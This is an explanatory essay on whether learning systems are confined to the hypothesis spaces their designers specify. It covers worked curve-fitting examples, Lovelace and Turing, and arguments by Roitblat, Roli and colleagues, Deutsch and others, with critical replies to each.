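# The "design space" objection to AI: are learning systems confined to the models their designers specify?

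## What the objection claims

The design-space objection claims that a learning system cannot get beyond the space of models its designers specified. It applies to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. On this view, the engineers define a range of possible programs, training picks one of them, and no amount of data can produce a program outside that range. If the objection is right, it matters for whether an AI system could ever come up with a new scientific concept or would only rearrange the concepts people gave it.

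In its plainest form the argument runs:

1. The designers of a learning system fix its architecture, meaning the structure of the calculation that turns inputs into outputs.
2. That structure contains adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers and nothing else.
3. Each setting of the numbers makes the system compute one particular function (one rule for getting from input to output), so the architecture fixes in advance the complete set of functions the system could compute.
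4. Therefore, whatever function the system ends up with after training was already in a set that its designers fixed.

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat makes a version of this objection. He rejects the common description of deep networks as learning their own representations, because "the structure of the network determines what representations it can derive". The argument comes from passages of his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* that appear in TechTalks' *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* (2021).

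Read strictly, the argument is sound for an ordinary trained network. If the architecture is fixed and training changes only the parameters, the result must be one of the functions that some setting of the parameters computes. (Engineers can also let a search procedure choose the architecture, but then they have specified the range of architectures, and the same argument applies to that range.) But this conclusion is very weak. People who press the objection usually want to show that the system cannot arrive at ideas that are new in a way anyone would care about. That requires a further premise, that the set of available functions leaves out something worth having, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

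### The terms

In this literature, a model is a function that computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Some large models have hundreds of billions of them. The architecture is everything about the computation that training does not change. In a neural network, which passes its input through successive layers of simple calculations, the architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, which units feed into which, and the calculation each unit performs.

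Training sets the parameters, as François Chollet and Matthew Watson describe in *What is deep learning*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025). The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. A loss function measures how far each output is from the one the engineers wanted, and an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Typically, after tens of passes over thousands of examples, the loss is small and training stops.

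The hypothesis space is the set of all functions a model can compute as its parameters vary. In their textbook, Chollet and Watson write that learning algorithms therefore "aren't usually creative" and are "merely searching through a predefined set of operations". Chollet created Keras, one of the standard software libraries for building neural networks, so the core of the objection has support within the field.

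The remaining term, inductive bias, means whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Jesse Dunietz, in Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016), explains the need for it with a puzzle in which 1 and 4 make 5, 2 and 5 make 12, and 3 and 6 make 21. One rule is to multiply the first number by one more than the second. Another is to add both numbers to the previous answer. Both rules fit all three lines, but they give 96 and 40 on the puzzle's last line. Nothing in the data shows which is right, so the engineer's choices determine which rule a program learns. A program that never receives the previous answer as an input cannot find the second rule, while one that does still needs some basis for favouring one rule over the other.

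### A worked example

Suppose the data consist of three points, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and an engineer decides to fit a straight line, y = wx + b. The architecture is the form of that equation, the parameters are w and b, and the hypothesis space is every straight line that isn't vertical. For the loss, take the mean squared error, which is the average over the points of the squared vertical gap between point and line. For these three points it comes to

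(2w² + 2(b − 1)² + b²) / 3

The w² term can only add to the error, so the best slope is w = 0. The remaining terms are smallest when b = 2/3. The best line is therefore the flat line y = 2/3, which misses the outer points by 1/3 each and the middle point by 2/3, giving a mean squared error of 2/9.

Repeating the three points a thousand times doesn't help, because every copy contributes the same three gaps and the average stays at 2/9. The points lie on a curve, but the hypothesis space contains no curves and y = 2/3 is already its best line, so a better training method doesn't help either.

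Now the engineer adds a squared term, giving y = ax² + wx + b. Setting a = 1 and the other two numbers to zero gives y = x², which passes through all three points, so the error drops to zero. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur use the same extension to explain what it means to raise a model's capacity. They add that the output is still a linear function of the parameters, so the method that fitted the line also fits the parabola. The only change was to the hypothesis space, and supporters of the objection would stress that a person made it.

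But the engineer wrote down only y = ax² + wx + b, which covers infinitely many curves, and whether training produces y = x² or another curve depends on the data. Given the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the same program would have produced y = 1 − x². The family contains a curve through any three points with different x-values, and the engineer will never have thought about most of these curves. So the designers specified the family, but not the model that training produces. The numbered argument needs only the claim about the family, though much of its intuitive appeal probably comes from hearing that claim as one about the model.

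### Representable and reachable

A function is representable if some setting of the model's numbers computes it. It is reachable if the actual training finds it with the available data and computing budget. The function y = x² is representable by the model with the squared term but not by the straight-line model. Whether it is also reachable for the model with the squared term depends on the training, data and computing budget.

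This can fail if the middle point is removed, leaving only (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The curve y = x² still fits perfectly, but so does every curve of the form y = ax² + (1 − a), including the flat line y = 1. Suppose the engineer starts all the parameters at zero and trains by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting parameters to reduce the loss. When the data don't determine all the parameters, as in this problem, gradient descent finds the perfect fit whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares. This result is well known, and the textbook chapter *Foundations of Supervised Learning* mentions it when discussing implicit bias. Here the result is a = b = 1/2, or y = x²/2 + 1/2. At x = 0 this curve gives 1/2 instead of 0, and its mean squared error over the original three points is 1/12. The right function was in the engineer's set, but training missed it because of a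 preference for small parameters that isn't in the engineer's equation.

Putting the middle point back removes the 1/12. No amount of copying removed the 2/9.

The same chapter names these failures. It divides learning into choosing a class of functions (by choosing an architecture, for instance) and then finding the best member of that class. It shows that a learner's excess error is at most the sum of three terms. Approximation error is the shortfall of the best function in the class, like the 2/9 of the flat line. Statistical error comes from having only a sample of the data, as when the middle point was missing. Optimization error arises when the search for the best fit stops early or gets stuck. Only approximation error concerns the design space in the strict sense.

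What a network can represent is easily confused with what it will learn. Mathematicians have proved that even simple networks can approximate any continuous function, but this is no evidence that training would find the function anyone wants. Nor does a trained system's failure to produce an idea show by itself that the architecture excluded it, since the training data may have lacked a relevant example.

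### Lovelace and Turing

A forerunner of the objection appeared in 1843, long before machine learning, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. In the last note, she cautioned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Its purpose, in her view, was to help people use what they already knew.

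Lovelace's claim allows for results that are new to everyone. In the preceding note, she had pointed out that nobody needs to have worked through a formula before the engine does, as long as somebody knows the series of operations. But people still had to supply the procedure, and machine learning changes that. According to Chollet and Watson, engineers now supply the inputs and the answers, and training produces the rules.

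The mathematician Alan Turing named "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and gave several replies to it. He remarked in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word "only", which appears in the familiar version (a machine can only do what we order it to do). He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching. He answered the claim that machines never surprise us by saying that they surprised him frequently, largely because he calculated in a hurry. He attributed this second claim to the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

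The fact that learning systems can surprise their designers does little to answer the design-space objection. An engineer may be surprised by the curve that a quadratic fit produces, but it still belongs to the family of curves the engineer specified.

Turing addressed the objection more directly in his remarks on learning. He proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, and he described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher. He asked how learning could change a machine's rules of operation if those rules describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He conceded that the rules are "quite time-invariant", but said that learning changes a lesser set of rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In modern terms, the architecture and the training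 procedure stay fixed while the parameters change. Turing thus more or less granted the objection's premises, but he denied that they give the designer much knowledge of the result, since a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

His other reply concerns the size of the space. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any other digital machine. If any such machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too. A critic who thinks that no program originates anything will reject that condition, but the argument does make it hard to blame a lack of originality on the design of one particular machine.

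### The positions today

Among present-day writers, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) build the most on the numbered argument. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, they hold that no program can escape its design space. They argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have for an agent, so no algorithm can deal with those uses, and only organisms can exploit new ones. They conclude that the current algorithmic approach to AI cannot achieve true general intelligence.

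The more modest position is that present systems are confined to what their designers specify, though later ones may not be. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that today's models work with concepts, candidate solutions and tests of success that people have mostly fixed beforehand. They treat this as a gap that better objectives and architectures might close. In the abstract of his talk *Roadmap to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Roitblat says that the researcher structures the problem "and thus the range of solutions to it". He says a generally intelligent agent would have to do this structuring itself, and nobody yet knows how to make that happen. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". He is pessimistic about current and foreseeable generative models, but he told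 TechTalks that the flaws of AI tend to be those of its creators and not inherent in computation.

Another reply, from learning theory, is that learning systems are indeed confined to their hypothesis space, but this matters little if the space contains a function arbitrarily close to every useful one.

Some readers won't take a side until someone explains what the claim means. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a thread about Roli and colleagues' paper on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter looked for a concrete account of what "organism" and "agent" mean in the paper and reported that "the whole paper is fog". The person who started the thread asked why anyone would need to give these systems a list of uses if they learn for themselves. It is clear exactly what lies outside the space when a straight line is fitted to three points, but much less clear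 what would count as an idea outside the space of a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

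## The case that no program can go beyond its given categories

Roli and colleagues apply the design-space objection to every program that could run on a digital computer, including those not yet written. The physicist David Deutsch and his followers make a related case about every program written so far. Roitblat claims less than either, but Roli and colleagues build on his account of general intelligence, so his survey of AI methods is the easiest place to start.

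### What every method so far has needed

In *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, Roitblat reviews the main methods of AI and finds that each needs people to represent the problem first. Symbolic AI, the main approach of the field's early decades, uses facts and rules that people write. Supervised learning replaces the rules with examples, but someone still has to turn the problem into sets of numbers for the inputs, the outputs and the model. Unsupervised learning doesn't need labelled answers, but it still needs a goal, such as sorting a company's customers into groups. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and people decide what it can try and what earns a reward. They often simplify the task as well. TechTalks gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that mastered the video game Dota 2 after its designers cut the number of playable characters.

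Roitblat told TechTalks that newer proposals, such as combining neural networks with written rules, "all still involve navigating within a pre-structured space". He writes that intelligent people can recognise that a problem exists, define it and find a way to represent it.

A survey like this can show that every method so far has the same gap. Roitblat doesn't say that future methods must have it too, and showing that would require a premise about all algorithms, which a survey can't establish.

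### The argument from new uses

Roli and colleagues take their list of the abilities that make up general intelligence from Roitblat's book. They accept that programs have become impressive at some of them, such as reasoning, learning and solving problems. They don't think anyone has fully formalised the others, which are using common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and creating new representations. They argue that all of these depend on finding new affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an agent's surroundings offer it, for good or ill. For example, a step lets you climb, and a locked door keeps you out.

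Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. Knowing one use of an object doesn't allow you to deduce another.
3. A program needs a predefined ontology, meaning a stock of objects, properties and relations, and it can only work deductively from that stock.
4. Therefore, anything new that a program produces is a recombination of what its ontology already contained.
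5. Organisms find uses that no such ontology contained.
6. Therefore, organisms do something that no algorithm can do, and no algorithm can have true general intelligence.

They support the premise about lists with the example of a screwdriver, which can open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They claim that nobody can know all its uses beforehand, not that it has infinitely many. The uses depend on people's goals and the actions they can take, which keep changing. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place. This works because of properties that the cork's makers didn't have in mind. Even the way we divide a thing into parts depends on its use. Someone who thinks of a car as transport will pick out the engine and the wheels, but someone who wants to fry eggs on it will care mainly about which surfaces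 get hot.

An engine block illustrates the premise about deduction. Its designers meant it to help propel a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight. Its cylinder bores can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack a coconut. If all you know is that it makes a good paperweight, you know it is heavy, but you can't conclude that it has hard, sharp corners.

Roli and colleagues illustrate this with an automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given starting state to a given goal. The planner could discover that an engine block opens coconuts if its ontology included the facts that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that breakable things break when hit against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. But a programmer who supplied those facts would already have made most of the discovery.

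They compare a program's world to a set of LEGO bricks. The bricks have fixed shapes and fit together in fixed ways, so every possible construction follows from the original rules, even though the number of constructions is enormous, or unlimited if the supply of bricks is. With sticky tape and a cutter, a builder could make pieces of any shape and join them anywhere, and nobody could write a complete list of components. They argue that people can create new components in this way, while programs can only combine the ones they are given.

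### Why more evidence doesn't help, on their view

Roli and colleagues go through the usual kinds of inference and argue that none of them gives a program new categories.

Someone who sees many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black is using induction, but they needed the categories "raven" and "black" first. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to a likely explanation, as when a car won't start and the driver suspects a dead battery. The driver can do this only because somebody has already divided the car into parts with functions. Deduction reaches only conclusions that are already implicit in its premises.

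They say the same of Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H and evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Bayes' rule requires a value for P(H), the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. Suppose a program uses Bayesian updating to design engine blocks that make better paperweights. If "this block can crack coconuts" is not among the program's hypotheses, that hypothesis has no prior probability, and no evidence about paperweights will supply one.

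They are right that updating doesn't add hypotheses to a list. But a designer can also specify hypotheses by a rule, for instance as every formula of a certain kind, and the program may then assign a high probability to a formula the designer never thought of. The quadratic fit in the previous section similarly produced a curve that nobody had written down. So the point about updating shows only that a program is confined to its hypothesis space, which the other side already grants.

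### Organisms and their goals

Roli and colleagues think that organisms can find new uses because they want things. A living cell constantly builds and repairs itself, and its parts exist by means of the whole. It therefore has the goal of staying alive, and things in its surroundings can be good or bad for it. They stress that having this goal doesn't require consciousness or even a nervous system, so bacteria have it too. An algorithm has nothing at stake, so in their view it can't tell what is relevant.

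They contrast this with the definition in Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. They say the outputs of such a system depend entirely on its inputs, so none of its actions originate from within. This isn't quite right for a program with memory, which can respond differently to the same input depending on what happened to it earlier. One could count everything the program has ever received as input, but then it is less obvious that a bacterium is different.

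The claim about goals is separate from the claim about lists. Suppose an engineer accepts a job opening coconuts, which doesn't interest her personally. Her goal comes from outside, but she can still notice the corner of the engine block. Likewise, even if programs never have goals of their own, they might still find new means to the goals people give them. Roli and his co-authors could answer that the engineer's ingenuity comes from a lifetime of wanting things. That may be true, but it's a claim about the psychology of invention, and they offer no experiment that tests it.

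### The robot and the coconut

Robots are a harder case for Roli and colleagues, because a robot with sensors can bump into things that its programmers never described. They imagine one that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, it might hit the block and register that it is hard and sharp. They ask how the robot could know that this matters and that the block also sliding to the left does not. Opening the coconut may require a combination of several such discoveries, and the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one. They conclude that it would be relying on "blind luck over some unknown time scale", unless its programmers had supplied the relevant knowledge, in which case it wouldn't be discovering anything.

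Blind luck sometimes works, though. A robot that breaks the coconut by accident and then repeats the movement has found a new use for the engine block, so this part of their argument is really about how long the search takes. The robot may also have learned something from other tasks, which falls between luck and pre-programming. If it has already broken eggs and bottles against hard edges, it has some reason to try the same with a coconut. It is odd that they leave this out, since they mention a few paragraphs earlier that robots learn from experience, for example to walk with a steadier gait.

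### Objections they answer, and Jaeger's later version

Roli and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that deep networks discover correlations nobody told them to look for, which might count as adding new categories. They reply that such a network still has an implicit ontology in the constraints of the algorithm and the training scenario, and that designers supply the function that measures success. They also consider the familiar point that programs surprise us, and reply that a surprising result still follows from the program's rules.

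They respond to the objection that future technology may overcome these limits by saying that they rule out general intelligence only in systems equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They are open to general intelligence in machines built from living cells.

They call it a "quite serious" objection that perhaps nobody can tell a true agent from a sophisticated algorithm that imitates one, which would make their argument of no practical importance. They reply that organisms maintain and repair themselves, and that their theory of agency explains more than a theory on which organisms merely process inputs. This is a reply to someone who doubts that organisms are agents, but it doesn't tell us whether an agent can do anything the imitation can't. If the imitation could do everything the agent does, including cracking coconuts, then their argument places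 no limit on what programs can produce.

Jaeger goes further in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". He argues that algorithms differ from living things in three ways: they don't manufacture themselves, their software is separate from their hardware, and they exist in a "small world" where every problem is already well defined. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems have no clear definition. He says an algorithm can't switch to a different frame because its model of the world is the only world it has. He applies this argument to language models too, and says they will never set their own goals.

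Jaeger nevertheless accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks, but he denies that they would be agents or understand anything while doing so. He calls the chance of a language model ever achieving natural agency "almost infinitesimally small", which is an odd description if the obstacle is one of principle, because the chance would then be zero.

He also discounts the patterns that a network finds, on the grounds that they were "fully precoded in the data". By that standard, the laws of planetary motion were precoded in Tycho Brahe's observations, but we still credit Kepler with discovering them.

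### Does "nobody can list it" mean "no program can compute it"?

The 2022 paper's argument depends mainly on the step from the first of these claims to the second, but the second doesn't follow from the first. A pocket calculator adds pairs of numbers that nobody listed in advance, because its designers gave it a rule for addition instead of a list of sums. To show that a task is beyond computation, one has to show that no rule can perform it, as well as that no list can cover every case.

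A very short program could, given enough time, list every use of an engine block that anybody will ever describe in a short English sentence. It would only have to print every string of up to 200 characters made from the 26 letters and a space. "Crack a coconut on the corner of the engine block" would be somewhere in the output. The list would be useless in practice, since it would have over 10^286 entries, nearly all of them gibberish. The hard part is then picking out the good uses. To do that, one has to find out whether the block would break the shell, by using physics or trying it, and whether anybody wants the coconut open, by asking. It isn't obvious that either is impossible for a program.

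The argument also has a logical gap. Even if every list of uses leaves some use out, it doesn't follow that organisms find uses which every program would miss, and Roli and colleagues need that stronger claim for their conclusion. A use missing from one program's ontology can be present in another's. Roli and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it had left out, though the process never ends.

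They compare their result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some truth unproved. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't help them much. Every truth of arithmetic is provable from some such set, since one can add it as an axiom. Gödel's proof also includes a mechanical procedure for constructing, from any such set, a truth that the set leaves unproved. So even where no complete list exists, a program can sometimes produce an item that a given list lacks.

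Roli and colleagues' conclusion that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable is also hard to demonstrate. No feat by a crow or a person could do so by itself. Any function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a program can store all the answers in a table, and everything a crow does in its life, at any finite level of detail, makes a finite record. Demonstrating the claim would require a theory of what organisms would do across an infinite range of situations, or evidence that the physics of organisms isn't computable. Roli and colleagues cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no single model captures everything a living system can do. But they report that other researchers have written a program that models the diagram on which Rosen based his argument.

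They could reply that a table compiled afterwards is irrelevant because nobody could have written it beforehand. It's true that nobody could have, and this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build general intelligence by entering facts about engine blocks by hand. But a limit on what designers can foresee does not establish the limit on programs that the paper claims.

### Learners that start from pixels or tokens

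The premise about a predefined ontology fits the planner well, but its meaning is less clear for a neural network whose inputs are only pixels or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes).

The Conscious Entities blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) makes a related argument that recognition can't work by rules, and so no algorithm can do it, because you have to recognise a thing before you can apply a rule to it. If recognition also worked by rules, you would first have to recognise the things those rules applied to, and so on in a circle. Image classifiers are a counterexample, because their rules apply to pixel values, which a camera supplies without recognising anything.

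The same example counts against the ontology premise. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236. Pictures of coconuts are a subset of these, but the engineers who chose the pixels did not specify that subset, and they would have chosen the same pixels even if they had never heard of coconuts. If a program sorts unlabelled pictures into groups and one group consists of coconuts, the program has a category that its designers did not list.

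Roli and colleagues would say that the category was implicit in the ontology. But in that sense, the ontology also contains every object that anyone will ever photograph, including objects nobody has invented yet. A program can't go beyond an ontology this broad, but the ontology excludes only things that make no difference to the program's inputs. That can be a real limit. A black-and-white camera can't show that two greys were red and green, though it can film a coconut breaking on an engine block. The argument seems persuasive because we picture the planner, with its short list of named objects. It seems to apply to every program only because any category missing from such a list is counted as implicit.

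They describe a riddle about numbers that is hard to solve with algebra but easy once you ignore the arithmetic and count the closed loops in the printed digits (an 8 has two and a 6 has one). They take this to illustrate a shift of perspective that algorithms can't make. A program that receives the digits as numbers would have no access to the loops, but one that receives a picture of the page would. That program might still fail to solve the riddle, but not because of its categories.

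They could better reply that a subset of pictures is not yet a concept. Something has to pick that subset out from all the others, and which subset it picks depends on the standard of success, which the designers chose. This is a reasonable point, and they make it themselves in answering the objection about deep networks. But it shifts the argument from categories to who sets the standard.

The word "deductively" also has two meanings in the argument. Every program works deductively in the sense that each step follows by rule from the previous one. But if a program fits a line to some measurements and uses it to predict the next one, the prediction can be wrong even when all the measurements are correct. A valid deduction can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the prediction is an induction about the world, although a deterministic calculation produced it.

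The LEGO comparison depends on the size of the bricks. A cutter makes a big difference with ordinary bricks, but if the bricks were as small as grains of sand, a builder using bricks alone could copy the shape of anything made with tape and a cutter to within the width of a grain.

Roli and colleagues have some evidence from research on artificial life. In the simulation Avida, small self-copying programs mutate and compete. Some have evolved into something like parasites, but such simulations always seem to stall at a certain level of complexity, as Roli and colleagues' argument predicts. The programs in Avida can use a "new" source of food only because the programmers marked it as food when they set up the simulation. However, the programs may stall more because their world is closed than because they are algorithms. No creature could discover a use for coconuts in a world that doesn't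 contain any, but a robot with a camera isn't in a closed world.

### Deutsch's version

Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, agrees that no existing program creates anything but insists that one could. In a shortened version of his essay *Creative blocks* (Oxford Martin School, 2012), he argues from what he calls the universality of computation. According to the laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object in as much detail as you like. Brains are physical objects, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does.

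If he is right, Roli and colleagues' conclusion is false as stated, because a program could emulate an organism that finds a use for an engine block. They would have to say either that the physics of organisms isn't computable or that an emulated discovery isn't a real one. Jaeger takes the second view, holding that algorithms can imitate agency but not reproduce it. As with the imitation objection, taking this view means giving up the claim that programs couldn't produce the same results.

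Deutsch argues that programs lack the ability to create explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that we guess theories rather than derive them from observations, and then try to find errors in our guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes that Bayesian updating is inadequate for creating explanations because it can only fine-tune existing guesses or choose among them. He also says that an artificial general intelligence would have no specifiable functionality, meaning that no fixed test could determine whether its output was successful.

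David Deutsch's example, quoted in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, is a program meant to find new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from its gravitational effects. Suppose you gave the programmers a list of acceptable explanations. If the program later produced one of them, it wouldn't be new, because you had already thought of it to write the list. As with the engine block, the argument starts from the fact that nobody can write down the new ideas in advance.

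Deutsch says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more and more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An artificial general intelligence, unlike these programs, could also decide not to win, or invent a different game. He therefore thinks that anyone who wants to build one will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

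### Knowledge creation as all or nothing

Some of Deutsch's followers, who call themselves critical rationalists, add that the ability to create knowledge doesn't come in degrees. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that guessing and criticising works for any subject, so an entity that can create some knowledge can create any knowledge. A version limited to some subjects would be harder to build, much as designing a special chip for a washing machine costs more than using a general-purpose one. According to the post, dogs create no knowledge and only run flexible routines that evolution gave them. Likewise, it says that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only used knowledge that its programmers had put there.

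This implies that better AI systems are not steps towards general intelligence. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points Deutsch made in a talk.

The washing machine is a poor analogy here. Its chip could in principle run any program, but the machine only washes clothes. A method can apply to any subject while a particular system that uses it is good for very little, because the system needs a source for its guesses and criticisms.

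Deutsch's followers and Roli and colleagues also disagree about which creatures have the special ability. Roli and colleagues attribute it to crows and chimpanzees that improvise with tools and, to some extent, to bacteria. Deutsch says that no living ape other than humans can even imitate a complex new behaviour, because that would require understanding what the behaviour is for. So one side sees a crow's toolmaking as creative, while the other sees it as a sophisticated routine. The argument that no program has the ability would be more convincing if its supporters agreed on which creatures do.

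### Can a program guess and test?

One reply is that programs can also make guesses and test them. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one commenter pointed out that you could write a program to generate random hypotheses about dark matter, work out what each one implies, discard those that conflict with the data and propose experiments for the rest. This might be very inefficient, but nobody would have to list the acceptable answers first.

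Another commenter, who was more sympathetic to Deutsch, replied that this is like proposing a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. Nobody could wait for it to finish. A program could instead evolve explanations by keeping the better ones and varying them, but it would need a way to tell which of two failed explanations was closer to a good one. When the first commenter said that creativity is just search, the other agreed but thought this no more helpful than saying that dark matter is just physics, and someone else compared it to defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms.

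By this point the two sides disagree about efficiency, not about what is possible in principle. The sceptics point out that nobody had an efficient enough method, but this doesn't show that a program can't have one.

Deutsch calls the human quest for understanding a search problem, in a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. But he denies that the search has a predetermined objective, since objectives are also ideas that we invent and revise. He adds that the whole space of ideas must be open to an artificial general intelligence, so that nobody could prove from its initial state that it will never have a particular idea. A program that prints every string of letters, with no limit on length, would easily meet this condition, because it would eventually print any given string. Deutsch also requires that the program choose which ideas to consider by its own standards, which is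 much harder.

He has a point that agreement with the data is not a sufficient standard. Infinitely many hypotheses about dark matter will agree with any finite set of observations, just as infinitely many curves pass through two points. The first commenter answered with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No program can carry it out in full, but the commenter said that people had implemented time-limited versions. A Popperian would object that a simple hypothesis is not necessarily a good explanation. However, *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* admits that critical rationalists can't yet formalise "explanation" or "criticism". Without a definition, it's hard to be confident that a given program isn't explaining or criticising.

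The commenters also argued about Deutsch's calendar example. Deutsch wrote that he had seen thousands of dates that began with "19" and was not surprised when they began with "20", which he took to show that we don't simply extrapolate from experience. The first commenter said that a learner with a richer history, such as every year from 1900 to 1999, could pick up how the digits advance and predict 2000. A defender of Deutsch replied that the amount of data isn't the issue, since looking at the calendar every second wouldn't help. The two were talking about different kinds of data. Repeating the same observation adds nothing, as with the copied points in the previous section, but observing how counting works elsewhere adds a lot, and people have done that by the time they read a calendar.

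### Whose knowledge was it?

Commenters on *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* brought up AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. The post's defenders said that the programmers had still supplied the important knowledge, because they knew that a program can learn chess by playing against itself and that this wouldn't work for poetry. One critic said that if the designs such programs produce really belong to the programmers, AlphaGo's developers must be the best Go players in the world.

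The joke points out a real confusion between knowing a method for finding good moves and knowing the moves. The programmers knew only the method. If knowing a method counts as knowing everything it will produce, then whoever invented long division already knew the answer to every division problem. AlphaZero did not invent self-play, but that shows only that it didn't create that particular piece of knowledge. The critical rationalists make the stronger claim that it created none.

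Another commenter mentioned Adam and Eve, two robot scientists designed to generate hypotheses, choose experiments that could refute as many of them as possible, and run those experiments in an automated laboratory. The system rediscovered some known yeast biology and, in later versions, found new information about several genes. The commenter said it had created knowledge in a narrow field but would never be able to run a nail salon. The post rules out this kind of partial ability. A defender answered that anything able to generate and test ideas and run experiments could in theory run a nail salon too. That follows from the all-or-nothing view, but it doesn't explain what Adam and Eve were doing if they weren't creating knowledge.

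The argument about animals followed the same pattern. A few groups of orcas catch seal pups by stranding themselves on the beach, and adults seem to teach this to their young. A defender of the theory first guessed that the explanation must lie in the orcas' genes. A critic had already complained that the theory was "utterly unfalsifiable", because its supporters could attribute any clever behaviour to the flexibility of an inherited routine.

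Failures raise a similar problem. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether people who can't do certain tasks refute his theory that all humans are universal explainers. Deutsch replied that brain damage can prevent someone from doing a task, but that if 24% of the population can't do it, the cause must be their software, not their hardware. He may be right, but if a person's failure at a task doesn't show that they lack the universal ability, then a program's failure doesn't show that the program lacks it.

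According to The One Percent Rule's *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch holds that there is no behavioural test for artificial general intelligence, because we can't tell by observation how much of the knowledge was in the input and how much the program created. If so, nobody could have established by watching AlphaGo play that all its knowledge came from its programmers. They would have to trace how the program arrived at its moves and compare that with what the programmers knew when they wrote it.

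## The case that present systems search a fixed frame

Cao and Yang give the fullest recent statement of the more modest position, which concerns only present systems. In their terms, people supply the frame that these systems search. A frame consists of the primitives (the basic units from which a system builds its descriptions or programs), the candidate solutions the system can consider, and the standard of success. In automated theorem proving, for instance, people choose the formal language in which a program writes its proofs and supply a checker that accepts or rejects each one.

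An impressive result doesn't count against this view if the system achieved it within a fixed frame. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) mentions two recent results in mathematics. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Anthropic's Claude took eleven days to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Gangloff points out that such systems pursued a fixed objective within a fairly fixed conceptual framework, in which mathematicians could already state what they wanted.

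### Inventing concepts and judging them

Cao and Yang's "vocabulary gap" is the difficulty of inventing a new primitive and keeping it for later use. Their examples include the concepts of entropy, the gene and the eigenvalue, which let people state and solve problems they could hardly have described before. They accept that current models form concepts, but say these come from the training data. They also cite recent studies in which language models' research ideas were narrow and mostly recombined existing ones. If a model does invent a useful concept during a task, it loses the concept when the text it is working on is gone.

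Cao and Yang's "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping. A verifier is the procedure that scores a candidate solution. They distinguish this problem from slow or expensive testing. A drug may need years of clinical trials, but researchers know what the trials are meant to show. People may be unable to state the problems that would prove a new concept's worth until they have the concept, and a verifier designed for the old problems might reject it. They say human science partly overcomes this because many researchers follow their own curiosity, and some apparently useless ideas survive until somebody finds a use for them.

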